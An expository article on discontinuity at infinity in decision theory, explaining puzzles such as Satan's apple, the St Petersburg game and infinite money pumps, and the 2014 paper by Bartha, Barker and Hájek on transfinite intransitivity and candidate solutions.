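# Discontinuity at infinity in decision theory: Bartha, Barker and Hájek's "Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg"

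## Infinite decision puzzles before 2014

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its desires and beliefs. Most of the intuitions behind its rules come from problems with finitely many options, and some of the rules fail when there are infinitely many. One such failure is discontinuity at infinity, in which an agent faces an endless series of choices that each look like an improvement, yet making all of them leaves the agent far worse off than stopping early would have. Philosophers had been collecting cases for some thirty years before a general definition of the problem appeared in 2014. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, presented the best known case, Satan's apple, and argued that a perfectly rational agent can knowingly bring about its own ruin.

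### Expected utility, dominance and money pumps

The usual rule of rational choice is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying it has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

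One option dominates another if it turns out better whatever else is the case, so dominance reasoning needs no probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, an agent receives a closed box and may also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing if she did not. Taking both boxes dominates, since the agent ends up $1,000 richer whatever the closed box contains. Under causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, the agent should also take both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Under the rival view, evidential decision theory, the choice counts as evidence about the prediction, and the agent should leave the $1,000.

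A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with the same goods as at the start but less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) credits the idea to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) and gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences that form a loop like this are intransitive. Alex owns a C and $100, and will pay a dollar for each trade to a preferred computer. After trading C for B, B for A and A for C, Alex has a C again but only $97. More elaborate pumps work even on an agent who foresees all the offers. Many philosophers conclude that intransitive preferences are irrational. In a pragmatic argument like this one, preferences or a decision theory count as irrational because they lead to a foreseeable, avoidable loss.

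The last tool is the mathematical fact that a sequence of values can approach one limit while the value at the end of the sequence is different. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with "Rouble trouble", a puzzle from 1999. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for a deal in which he receives roubles in rounds and burns one each time. At 12:00 he gets ten roubles, with serial numbers 1 to 10, and burns number 1. At 12:30 he gets the next ten and burns number 2, at 12:45 he gets another ten and burns number 3, and so on at ever shorter intervals, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before 1:00. After n rounds he holds 9n roubles, so the limit of the amounts is infinite. But at 1:00 he has nothing, because he has burned every rouble in the round matching its serial number, such as number 500 in round 500.

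### The St Petersburg game

The most famous puzzle about values that can grow without limit goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In its standard form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if the first head comes on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

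A player who goes by expected value should therefore pay any finite fee for a single game, even though the prize is $2 half the time and no more than $4 three times out of four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Gabriel Cramér proposed a solution in 1728, based on the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a person the richer they are. This works for the original monetary prizes, but larger prizes can always make up for the diminishing value of a dollar, and the modern version awards utility directly, 2^n units of it. That leaves more drastic remedies, such as Kenneth Arrow's proposal that a rational agent's utilities must be bounded, so that no outcome can exceed a fixed ceiling.

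Every prize in the St Petersburg game is finite, so an agent who values playing it infinitely knows beforehand that any winnings will be worth less than the chance to play. Hájek and Nover (2006) nonetheless defended the infinite valuation by comparing the full game with shortened versions. If the game is called off when no head has come by toss n, it is worth n. The full game never pays less than a shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than any finite n. Its infinite value is the limit of the shortened games' values, so there is no discontinuity at infinity in this case.

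Dominance also helps where expected utility fails. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected value, so expected value ranks them equally, but almost anyone would rather play Petrograd, and dominance explains why. Dominance therefore looks more dependable than expected utility when infinities are involved, which is why a puzzle where following dominance harms the agent is so uncomfortable.

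### Wine, the devil and Donald

In 1983 John Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter wine, which "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). On any given day it is too early to drink the wine, because it will be better the next day, but an owner who always waits for that reason will never drink it.

In 1988 Edward Gracely presented a case with infinite stakes, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells. Ms C is in hell, and the devil offers her one game of chance, which will send her to heaven if she wins and keep her in hell for ever if she loses. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 tomorrow and 3/4 the day after. After a year it is about 0.997268, and waiting one more day adds only about 0.000007. But 0.000007 of an infinite good is still infinite, while another day in hell adds only a finite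 amount of torment, so each day it seems that she should wait. Her chance of winning approaches 1 as she waits, but if she follows this reasoning for ever, she never plays and her chance of leaving is 0.

The arithmetic in Gracely's case is shaky, because if heaven has infinite utility, so does a one-half chance of heaven, and adding an eternity in hell leaves no well-defined sum. "Trumped", which Arntzenius and colleagues adapted from a 1997 puzzle, uses no infinite prizes. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal in which he spends tomorrow in Hell and the next two days in Heaven, then returns to Purgatory for good. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. If a day in Heaven counts as +1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory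 as 0, stopping after n deals gives him 2n − n = n. If he accepts every deal, he spends eternity in Hell and never collects any of the days in Heaven he has earned.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald makes an ordinary mistake. He weighs each offer without asking which later offers he will accept, although his fate depends on the whole pattern of his choices. The story also leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God makes another offer after a refusal. They therefore built a harder case, in which the agent takes all the later choices into account and still fares badly.

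### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden for her greed. Either way she eats what she took. She cares most about staying in the Garden and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

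Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, put numbers on the story. Piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth, and the utility of each piece equals its size, so that piece n is worth 1/2^n. Expulsion costs 10. Satan offers the pieces at shrinking intervals and is done within two minutes. A complete list of which pieces Eve takes and which she refuses is a profile, and the profiles that matter most have these utilities:

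| Profile | Utility |
|---|---|
| Take nothing | 0 |
| Take piece 1 only | 1/2 |
| Take the first 10 pieces | 1023/1024 |
| Take the first n pieces | 1 − 1/2^n |
| Take every piece | 1 − 10 = −9 |

The utilities of "take the first n pieces" climb towards 1. The profile that this sequence converges to, "take every piece", has utility −9.

Satan argues for one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. If Eve is going to take only finitely many of the others, adding piece 1 keeps the total finite, so she stays in the Garden and gains 1/2. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, God will expel her whether or not she takes piece 1, so she is still better off with the extra half apple. Taking piece 1 therefore dominates refusing it. The same reasoning applies to piece 2, with a gain of 1/4, and to every other piece. Eve agrees each time and is expelled from the Garden, nine units worse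 off than if she had refused every piece.

Every utility in this story is between −10 and 1, so capping utilities, a drastic solution to the St Petersburg paradox, doesn't solve this puzzle. Eve's preferences are also transitive, because she ranks her profiles by their numerical values. By contrast, the self-torturer in Warren Quinn's well-known puzzle, which also involves small steps, has cyclic preferences. He wears a device with 1,001 settings and gets $10,000 each time he turns up the current by an amount too small to feel. He prefers every setting to the one before it, but he also prefers setting 0 to the agony of setting 1,000.

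### All at once, or piece by piece

Arntzenius and colleagues split the puzzle in two. If Eve has to settle on a complete profile in a single decision, they reject the step from "taking piece 1 dominates refusing it" to "rationality requires a profile that includes piece 1". The step seems safe because it holds in finite cases. Suppose someone dressing for a party has a pair of green trousers that goes better than any other pair with every combination of shoes, socks and the rest. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best. Any outfit without the green trousers could be improved by swapping them in, so a rational person wears them.

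The proof requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best combination of choices. She can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, and any infinite selection is worse than taking nothing. If rationality always required the dominant option for each piece, it would require her to take them all, which is absurd because she has many better options, including taking nothing. They conclude that in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to choose dominant options.

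There is no exact answer to what Eve should take, but with Meacham's numbers she can do well by taking many pieces and stopping. The first twenty bring her within a millionth of a utility of 1, which she cannot reach. This advice fails when utility has no upper limit, as when God lets someone choose any finite lifespan and each further year is worth as much as the last. Arntzenius and colleagues say that in such a case one can only rank the choices, two years above one and three above two, and give up on asking which is rational in an absolute sense.

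If Eve instead decides about the pieces one at a time, in order, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit now to a course of future choices. If she can, she faces the same single big decision as before, and can bind herself to taking only the first million pieces, say, and keep her home. If she cannot, the answer depends on how she thinks her present choice will affect her later ones. If she is sure that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it, since refusing every piece is worth 0 and taking every piece is worth −9. This influence has to be extremely reliable. As Jamie Dreier pointed out, if she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, then with probability 1 she takes infinitely many.

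The remaining case is an Eve who cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. She can treat those later choices as fixed, so Satan's argument succeeds, and rationality requires her to take every piece. Resolving to stop at a million does not help, because she will have a compelling reason to take piece 1,000,001 when it is offered.

Arntzenius and colleagues know that this is hard to accept, and they offer another version to make it more plausible. Infinitely many advisors decide for Eve, each in a separate cubicle, each responsible for one piece and each wanting only what is best for her. Advisor 37 is certain of having no effect on the others, and we can even suppose that they have all decided already. Advisor 37 should then say "take it", and so should every other advisor, but together their decisions get Eve expelled. An evidential decision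 theorist might argue that if the advisors resemble each other, each has a reason to refuse, because refusing is evidence that the others refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't count such evidence as a reason to refuse.

In their view, Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his desires, whereas Eve needs to be bound even though her desires never change. This verdict rests on a principle that they defend only briefly: rationality applies to single decisions made at particular times, and if each decision in a series is faultless, the series has no further fault.

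The same reasoning undermines pragmatic arguments based on Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds individually favourable but that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee (1999) devised an infinite one, in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tail comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if no tail ever comes. Bet 2 loses $4 if the first tail comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 on toss 2 and pays $21 on toss 3, and the pattern continues. The expected values of the bets are $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which add up to $2. But someone who takes them all loses exactly $1 however the coin falls (3 − 4, 9 − 10, 21 − 22 and so on). If rationality does not require an agent to accept every favourable offer in an infinite set, then the sure loss is no evidence that the agent's beliefs or desires are defective.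 Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

### Meacham's objection

Meacham thinks that the appeal to binding excuses decision theory too easily. He draws from it what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Binding here has to mean having extra options, acts that take the agent straight to the outcome of a whole plan. It cannot mean willpower, because a strong-willed agent who follows standard decision theory would plan to do what the theory prescribes at each step, carry out the plan, and take every piece.

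Meacham's main argument is a comparison with mixed acts, in which an agent lets a chance device decide. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As soon as the man settles on Aleppo, he has reason to prefer Damascus, and vice versa, so causal decision theory gives him no stable answer. Some defenders of the theory reply that the problem disappears if he can toss a coin. Meacham agrees, but says this is only because the coin changes the man's situation. It gives him infinitely many options, one for each way of setting the odds, and because even Death cannot predict how it will land, it raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. The man in the original story has no such coin, and the theory still treats him oddly. The usefulness of a coin does not excuse this, just as the usefulness of omniscience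 would not excuse a decision theory that failed everyone who lacked it.

Likewise, the claim that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is about a different situation from the one she is in.

Meacham grants that if no decision rule could keep an Eve who cannot bind herself in the Garden, it would be unfair to count her expulsion against any one rule, since "ought" implies "can". But some rules do better. Under one of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, the agent ranks complete strategies by their expected utility, judged by her initial beliefs and desires, and then at each step performs the act that a top-ranked strategy picks out. Since Eve has no best strategy, he lets one that comes close enough count. She may then stop after 100 pieces, with no binding and no special willpower. Theories of planning and resolve by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go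 further and require her to stop if she has planned to. Meacham also sketches a version that coordinates the choices of different people, which is what the advisors in their cubicles would need.

The Binding Principle also creates a problem for the people who proposed it. Causal decision theorists have long had to explain why evidential decision theorists end up richer in Newcomb's problem. One reply is to find cases where evidential reasoning loses money. In one such case, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it. An evidential bettor backs the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 overall, while a causal bettor backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. But an evidential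 bettor who could bind herself beforehand would back the Yankees too, so under the Binding Principle the case no longer counts against evidential decision theory. Binding does not help the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem in the same way if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born.

Meacham counts Eve's expulsion as a mark against standard decision theory, but not as a refutation, and he admits that his own alternatives have awkward results. Under cohesive decision theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there, because her best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she will probably fail to follow it. The theory also permits Eve to refuse piece 101 even when she is certain that taking it would give her more apple and not affect whether she is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues consider that refusal a mistake, whatever strategy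 it is part of.

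## The 2014 paper: three puzzles and a general definition

That dispute is about what Eve should do and whether her expulsion counts against the usual rules of choice. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek 2014) aims to describe the whole class of decision problems that includes hers. According to the paper, these problems share a discontinuity at infinity. The agent has an infinite sequence of choices, each of which some plausible principle recommends, and the sequence converges to a limit choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities of the choices in the sequence.

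The entry on infinity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Hájek co-wrote, quotes a slightly broader wording from the paper, in which the limit choice has a utility "distinct from, and typically much lower than" the limit of the utilities. The entry applies the term to Pollock's wine, where the sequence of later and later openings converges to never opening the bottle, the worst option. The owner knows the outcome of each action, so the problem arises only because there are infinitely many actions to choose from. It remains even if the owner may open the bottle only on the hour.

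Bartha and colleagues credit the phrase "discontinuity at infinity" to Atkinson and Johnson, who used it in physics in 2010 when comparing very large ensembles with infinite ones. Atkinson and Johnson see no mathematical paradox in a gap between a limit and the value at infinity, because the two are different things. Donald's roubles are an example, since the limit of his holdings is infinite, yet he has none at 1:00. But Eve has to choose, and the principles that favour eating each piece of apple don't reveal the gap.

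### Saint Peter, St Petersburg and the apple

The paper's three puzzles are Saint Peter, a variant of the St Petersburg game, and Satan's apple. Saint Peter involves no chance. The agent's strategy determines the outcome, so ranking the outcomes also ranks the strategies. The St Petersburg variant has an endless series of strategies, B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, each giving the agent some chance of winning ever larger prizes.

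In its original form the apple is messier than this, because Eve can skip pieces and come back for later ones. Bartha and colleagues therefore often use a simplified apple with two changed rules, which make it a close analogue of the other puzzles. God now banishes Eve only if she takes every piece, and once she refuses a piece she can't take any more. Here is how the two versions compare, with Meacham's utilities (piece n is worth 1/2^n and expulsion costs 10):

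| | Original apple | Simplified apple |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | Satan offers the next piece | The offers end |
| God expels Eve if she takes | Infinitely many pieces | Every piece |
| Possible profiles | Every selection of pieces | Stop after 0, 1, 2, 3 … pieces, or never stop |
| Best profile | None | None |
| Worst profile | None | Take every piece (−9) |

The original apple has no worst profile because Eve can be expelled after eating an arbitrarily small share of it. If she takes every piece except the first, she ends up at −9.5, and if she refuses the first ten and takes all the rest, she ends up just above −10. The simplified rules remove these cases, so her profiles form a single sequence in which each is slightly better than the one before, followed by one disastrous profile.

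The new rules also make dominance a relation between complete profiles. Satan originally held Eve's other choices fixed and asked whether she should add piece 1. She can't hold them fixed any more, since refusing piece 1 cancels all the later offers. Nothing about the world is uncertain, so one profile dominates another whenever its outcome is better. "Stop after two pieces" dominates "stop after one", "stop after three" dominates "stop after two", and all of them dominate "take every piece". Every profile has another that dominates it, so a rule against choosing dominated options would forbid them all. Whether Eve should take a piece she is offered also depends on whether she will manage to stop later.

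In the St Petersburg variant, the strategies B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on all have infinite expected value, so expected value ranks none of them above any other. Bartha and colleagues still see a reason to prefer each strategy to the one before it: for the larger prizes, the later strategy gives twice the chance of winning at least that much. This is close to stochastic dominance, where one gamble beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some. The principle is plausible but goes beyond expected utility. They admit that the ranking is less secure here than in the other puzzles, and for the rest of the paper they concentrate on Saint Peter and the apple. That choice also helps to answer anyone who distrusts infinite expectations, since every utility in the apple story is finite and bounded.

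### When profiles converge

Saying that a sequence of choices "converges" to taking every piece requires a definition of convergence that does not mention utilities. The natural definition for Eve's profiles treats each piece separately. A sequence of profiles converges to a limit profile if, for every piece, all the profiles from some point onwards agree with the limit profile on whether Eve takes that piece. That point can come later for later pieces.

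The sequence "take the first piece", "take the first two", "take the first three" and so on converges to "take every piece", even though each profile in it leaves out infinitely many pieces. It converges because every profile from the 500th onwards includes piece 500, and the same holds for any other number.

Other sequences behave differently. In the original apple puzzle, the sequence "take only piece 1", "take only piece 2", "take only piece 3" and so on converges to "take nothing", because each piece is taken in only one profile. The utilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on approach 0, which is the utility of taking nothing, so this sequence has no gap. If Eve instead refuses the first n pieces and takes all the others, the profiles also converge to "take nothing" as n grows, but God expels her under every one of them, and their utilities approach −10. The limit profile is then ten units better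 than the limit of the utilities. This is a discontinuity in the broader sense, but Eve has no reason to follow this sequence, because each profile is worse than the one before.

### Transfinite intransitivity

An ordinary preference cycle has a finite number of steps. If A < B means that the agent prefers B to A, then Alex, who went round in a circle with his computers, has preferences of the form

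C < B < A < C.

Bartha and colleagues define an infinite counterpart, which they call transfinite intransitivity. A preference ordering has this property if there are options such that

A < A₁ < A₂ < A₃ < …, and the sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … converges to A.

Each option in the sequence is better than the one before, and A is worse than all of them, yet the sequence converges to A. In the apple puzzle, A is "take every piece" and Aₙ is "take the first n pieces". The utilities of the options Aₙ are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1, while the utility of A is −9.

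Eve's preferences resemble a cycle only when one considers an infinite sequence of profiles together with its limit. Utilities represent her preferences, which are transitive in the ordinary sense, so she could rank any finite set of profiles without contradicting herself and name the best one. No assignment of numbers could represent Alex's preferences, because the number for C would have to be smaller than itself.

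The difference affects how a defender of transitivity can reply. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* deals with finite cases like the self-torturer's, in which each repetition of an action brings a significant benefit with a negligible drawback. A defender of transitivity can answer that at least one of the steps must have been a mistake, because if each of finitely many steps were an improvement, and preferences were transitive, the last position would have to be better than the first. That answer doesn't work in Eve's case, because each step from n pieces to n + 1 adds a definite amount of apple with no drawback, and none of them is the step at which God expels her.

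### The connection with continuity

A utility function is continuous if, whenever a sequence of options converges to a limit option, their utilities converge to the utility of that limit. Bartha and colleagues connect continuity with transfinite intransitivity. The simple direction of this connection is that an agent with a continuous utility function can't have transfinitely intransitive preferences.

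Suppose that A < A₁ < A₂ < … and that the sequence converges to A. If utility were continuous, the utilities of A₁, A₂ and so on would have to converge to the utility of A. But they can't, because they start above it and keep rising. If God dropped the threat of expulsion, Eve's utilities would still be 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, but taking every piece would be worth 1. Utility would then be continuous, and repeated improvement would lead her to the best profile.

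The converse is not quite true, since a utility function can jump without producing an endless series of improvements. Suppose Eve cares only about staying in the Garden, and every profile that lets her stay is worth 1. Her utility still drops from 1 to −9 at "take every piece", but she has no reason to take a second piece. Or suppose each further piece makes her slightly queasy, so that stopping after n pieces is worth 1 + 1/2^n. Her utility still drops at the end, but now each further piece also makes her worse off.

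An appendix to the paper gives the conditions under which a jump does produce transfinite intransitivity. Write U(x) for the utility of an option x, and U′(x) for the limit of the utilities of other options as they get closer and closer to x. The theorem assumes that this limit exists at every option. It also requires that a countable series of shrinking neighbourhoods can close in on each option, which holds in all the paper's examples. (In the apple, such a neighbourhood consists of the profiles that agree with a given profile about the first so many pieces.) The preferences are then transfinitely intransitive if and only if some option x meets two conditions:

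- (a) U(x) < U′(x), so that x is worse than the limit of the utilities around it.
- (b) Every neighbourhood of x contains an option other than x whose utility is below U′(x).

The words "other than x" are essential. By condition (a), x always has a utility below U′(x), so without those words condition (b) would add nothing, and the theorem would wrongly apply to the Eve who cares only about staying in the Garden.

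One half of the proof starts from a transfinitely intransitive ordering. The options in its rising sequence get arbitrarily close to x, and their utilities rise towards U′(x) without reaching it. These utilities are all greater than U(x), so U(x) is less than U′(x), and both conditions hold.

For the other half, we have to build a rising sequence from the two conditions. Condition (b) lets us choose an option with utility below U′(x) from each of the shrinking neighbourhoods of x. These options converge to x, so their utilities approach U′(x), though not necessarily in increasing order. But since each utility is below U′(x), some later option must come closer, so we can skip ahead to an option better than the last one kept. Repeating this gives a sequence of ever better options that still converges to x. By condition (a), their utilities eventually rise above U(x). Discarding the options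 before that point leaves a rising sequence that converges to x and contains only options better than x.

The simplified apple meets both conditions at "take every piece". The limit of the utilities is 1, the profile itself is worth −9, and every profile that stops after finitely many pieces is worth less than 1. The other profiles have no neighbours arbitrarily close to them, but this doesn't matter because the proof uses the limit only at "take every piece". The theorem doesn't cover the original apple, because the utilities there have no limit at any profile, including "take nothing". Every neighbourhood of a profile, however small, contains some profiles under which Eve stays in the Garden and others under which God expels her. Her preferences are still transfinitely intransitive, because the sequence from "take the first piece" onwards satisfies the definition directly. Bartha and colleagues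 know of no simple necessary and sufficient condition that covers cases where the limits don't exist.

They also state the connection without using utilities. On a standard definition, a complete preference ordering is continuous only if, for every option B, the set of options at least as good as B contains the limit of every convergent sequence within it. Let B be "take the first piece". The profiles "take the first two", "take the first three" and so on are all at least as good as B, but they converge to "take every piece", which is worse than B. So Eve's preferences are themselves discontinuous, whatever scale one uses to measure them.

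### An infinite money pump

If Eve's preferences are so similar to a cycle, a trader should be able to exploit them in the same way. Bartha and colleagues argue that agents in these puzzles are open to a money pump. The following illustration uses Meacham's utilities and made-up fees in units of utility.

Before anyone eats anything, Eve holds a ticket that commits her to "take every piece", worth −9. A broker offers to exchange it for a "first piece only" ticket, worth 1/2, for a fee of 1. She gains 8.5 after the fee, so she agrees. The broker then offers to add piece 2 to her ticket, then piece 3, and so on, each time for half what the piece is worth to her. He makes the offers at ever shorter intervals, so that infinitely many fit into an hour.

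| Ticket | Utility of the ticket | Fee for the latest swap | Total fees | Eve's position after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every piece | −9 | – | 0 | −9 |
| First piece only | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First 2 pieces | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1.125 | −0.375 |
| First 3 pieces | 7/8 | 1/16 | 1.1875 | −0.3125 |
| First 4 pieces | 15/16 | 1/32 | 1.21875 | −0.28125 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Take every piece | −9 | – | 1.25 | −10.25 |

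The fees after the first are 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 1/4, so the total is 1.25. At the end of the hour Eve again holds a ticket for "take every piece", but she is 1.25 worse off. The broker could then begin again and take another 1.25 from her in the next hour.

The last row of the table assumes that Eve holds the limit profile after infinitely many swaps. This assumption is natural, because each piece goes onto her ticket at some swap and no later swap removes it. But the swaps determine only what she holds at each moment before the hour ends, so what she holds at the end is a separate assumption. If the ticket became void at that point, for instance, she would not be back where she began.

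Alex's money pump needs no such assumption, because it ends after three trades. Each swap leaves Eve better off, and if trading stopped after the fourth swap or any later one, she would keep a gain of more than 8.5 over her starting position. Her position after fees climbs towards −0.25 with each swap but drops to −10.25 once she has made all infinitely many, so Eve's money pump is itself a case of discontinuity at infinity.

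Eve's problem is also harder to fix than Alex's. Alex could end the trades at A by changing a single preference, the one for C over A. If Eve likewise decided that an eighth piece was not worth having once she had seven, the broker could offer her pieces 8 and 9 together. Even if she revised her comparisons between any finite number of profiles, he could still begin with a ticket for more pieces than any of those profiles contain.

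## The 2014 paper's candidate solutions and its verdict on money pumps

The broker can pump Eve only if she accepts every swap, so Bartha and colleagues look for a reason a rational agent in her position would stop. They consider binding, then Eve's beliefs about her own later choices, and finally a model in which those beliefs change as she deliberates. They conclude that if no such solution works, money pump arguments are invalid.

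### A norm for people with ropes

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an Eve who can't bind herself is unlucky rather than irrational. Bartha and colleagues set aside Meacham's criticisms of this defence and raise their own. Saying that an Eve who can bind herself must not take every piece requires a norm against taking them all. But on the same view, an Eve who can't bind herself must accept each piece as it comes. She could not satisfy both requirements if the norm applied to her too, so it must apply only to agents who can bind themselves.

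That restriction is odd, because the two Eves have the same desires and either one ends up at −9 if she takes everything. The only difference is that one of them can bind herself in advance, much as Ulysses did with his rope. The same pattern of choices would then be irrational for people who can bind themselves and rationally required for people who can't.

Binding also fails to distinguish Eve from Alex, the man with the cyclic preferences about computers. He too would keep his money if he could bind himself to refuse every trade, so if being unable to bind herself excuses Eve, it should also excuse him. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers this defence in finite cases by adding the option of binding at a price so high that the agent will turn it down and face the original offers. The same reply works in Eve's case. Binding can gain her at most 10 units, the difference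 between −9 and almost 1, so if it also takes away more than 10 units, she does better to eat the whole apple and leave the Garden.

### What Eve expects of herself

Perhaps Eve should ask how likely she is to go on taking pieces. In the simplified apple, where a refusal ends the offers, suppose her credence (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that she will take every piece is 0.01. If she doesn't take them all, she thinks the chance of stopping after exactly i pieces is 1/2^i. Each piece she takes rules out one more way of stopping but is compatible with taking everything. After n pieces, her credence that she will take them all is therefore

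0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/2^(n−1)).

With Meacham's utilities, her choice at piece n looks like this:

| Piece offered | Credence in taking all, if she takes this piece | Expected utility of taking it | Utility of refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.41 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.84 | −7.38 | 0.998 |

Eve should take two pieces and refuse the third. Bartha and colleagues' general formula implies that if she starts with any positive credence in taking all the pieces, that credence approaches 1 as she takes more, however she divides the rest among the possible stopping points. Even if she starts at one in a billion, with the same chances of stopping, she should refuse piece 14.

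The argument fails if Eve's initial credence that she will take every piece is 0. Suppose she is certain that she will stop somewhere but has no idea where. As long as she gives some probability to getting as far as she has, no piece she takes can raise her credence in taking them all above 0. Every further piece then looks safe, so her certainty that she will stop leads her to take the whole apple.

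The argument also causes a problem when it succeeds. Once Eve sees that she will refuse piece 3, she should be certain that she will stop at two pieces, which is not what she believed when she did the calculation. She now has to ask what she would do if she took piece 3 after all. If she thinks she would stop soon afterwards, piece 3 looks attractive again. The usual definition of conditional probability can't be used to answer the question, because it involves dividing by the probability that she takes piece 3, which is now 0. Bartha and colleagues note this problem too.

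### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms developed a theory of deliberative dynamics in 1990 for agents whose decisions affect their own beliefs. The agent starts with probabilities for her acts, works out the expected utilities, shifts some probability towards the better acts, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dicing with death* illustrates the need for this theory with a man whom Death awaits in either Aleppo or Damascus. The man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes. If he is wholly undecided, he gives himself an even chance of survival with or without the coin, so the fee seems wasted. But if this reasoning inclines him to stay in Damascus, he should think it more likely that Death is there, and his calculation is then out of date.

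Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, reject the starting point, because they deny that an agent can assign probabilities to the acts she is deciding between. Bartha and colleagues explore the model anyway. Let q_n be Eve's credence that she would take piece n if she had taken all the earlier ones. These conditional credences are basic in the model, so they exist even for situations she is sure she will never reach. She revises them as she deliberates, not as she watches herself eat. The rule, known as the replicator dynamics, is

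new q_n = q_n × U(take) / [q_n × U(take) + (1 − q_n) × U(refuse)],

where U(take) and U(refuse) are the expected utilities of taking and refusing piece n. The rule needs positive utilities, so we add a constant to all of them, say 11. Suppose Eve is undecided about piece 1 (q₁ = 0.5) and sure that she would refuse piece 2. Taking piece 1 is then worth 11.5 and refusing it 11, so q₁ rises to 5.75/11.25, or about 0.511. With further rounds it approaches 1.

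Her chance of taking every piece, once she has taken n, is the product of all the later credences, q_(n+1) × q_(n+2) × … and so on. Whether this product is above 0 depends on how quickly the credences approach 1. Compare two patterns, both starting from piece 2:

- If q_i = 1 − 1/i², the chance of taking everything after n pieces is n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 after one piece and 10/11 after ten.
- If q_i = 1 − 1/i, the chance is 0 however many pieces she has taken. After ten pieces she has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the millionth.

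In both patterns Eve is almost certain to take any given late piece, but her doubts, 1 − q_i, have a finite sum in the first (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) and an infinite sum in the second (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …). Bartha and colleagues prove that, in general, Eve's chance of taking every piece is 0 at every stage if the sum is infinite, and approaches 1 as she takes more pieces if the sum is finite.

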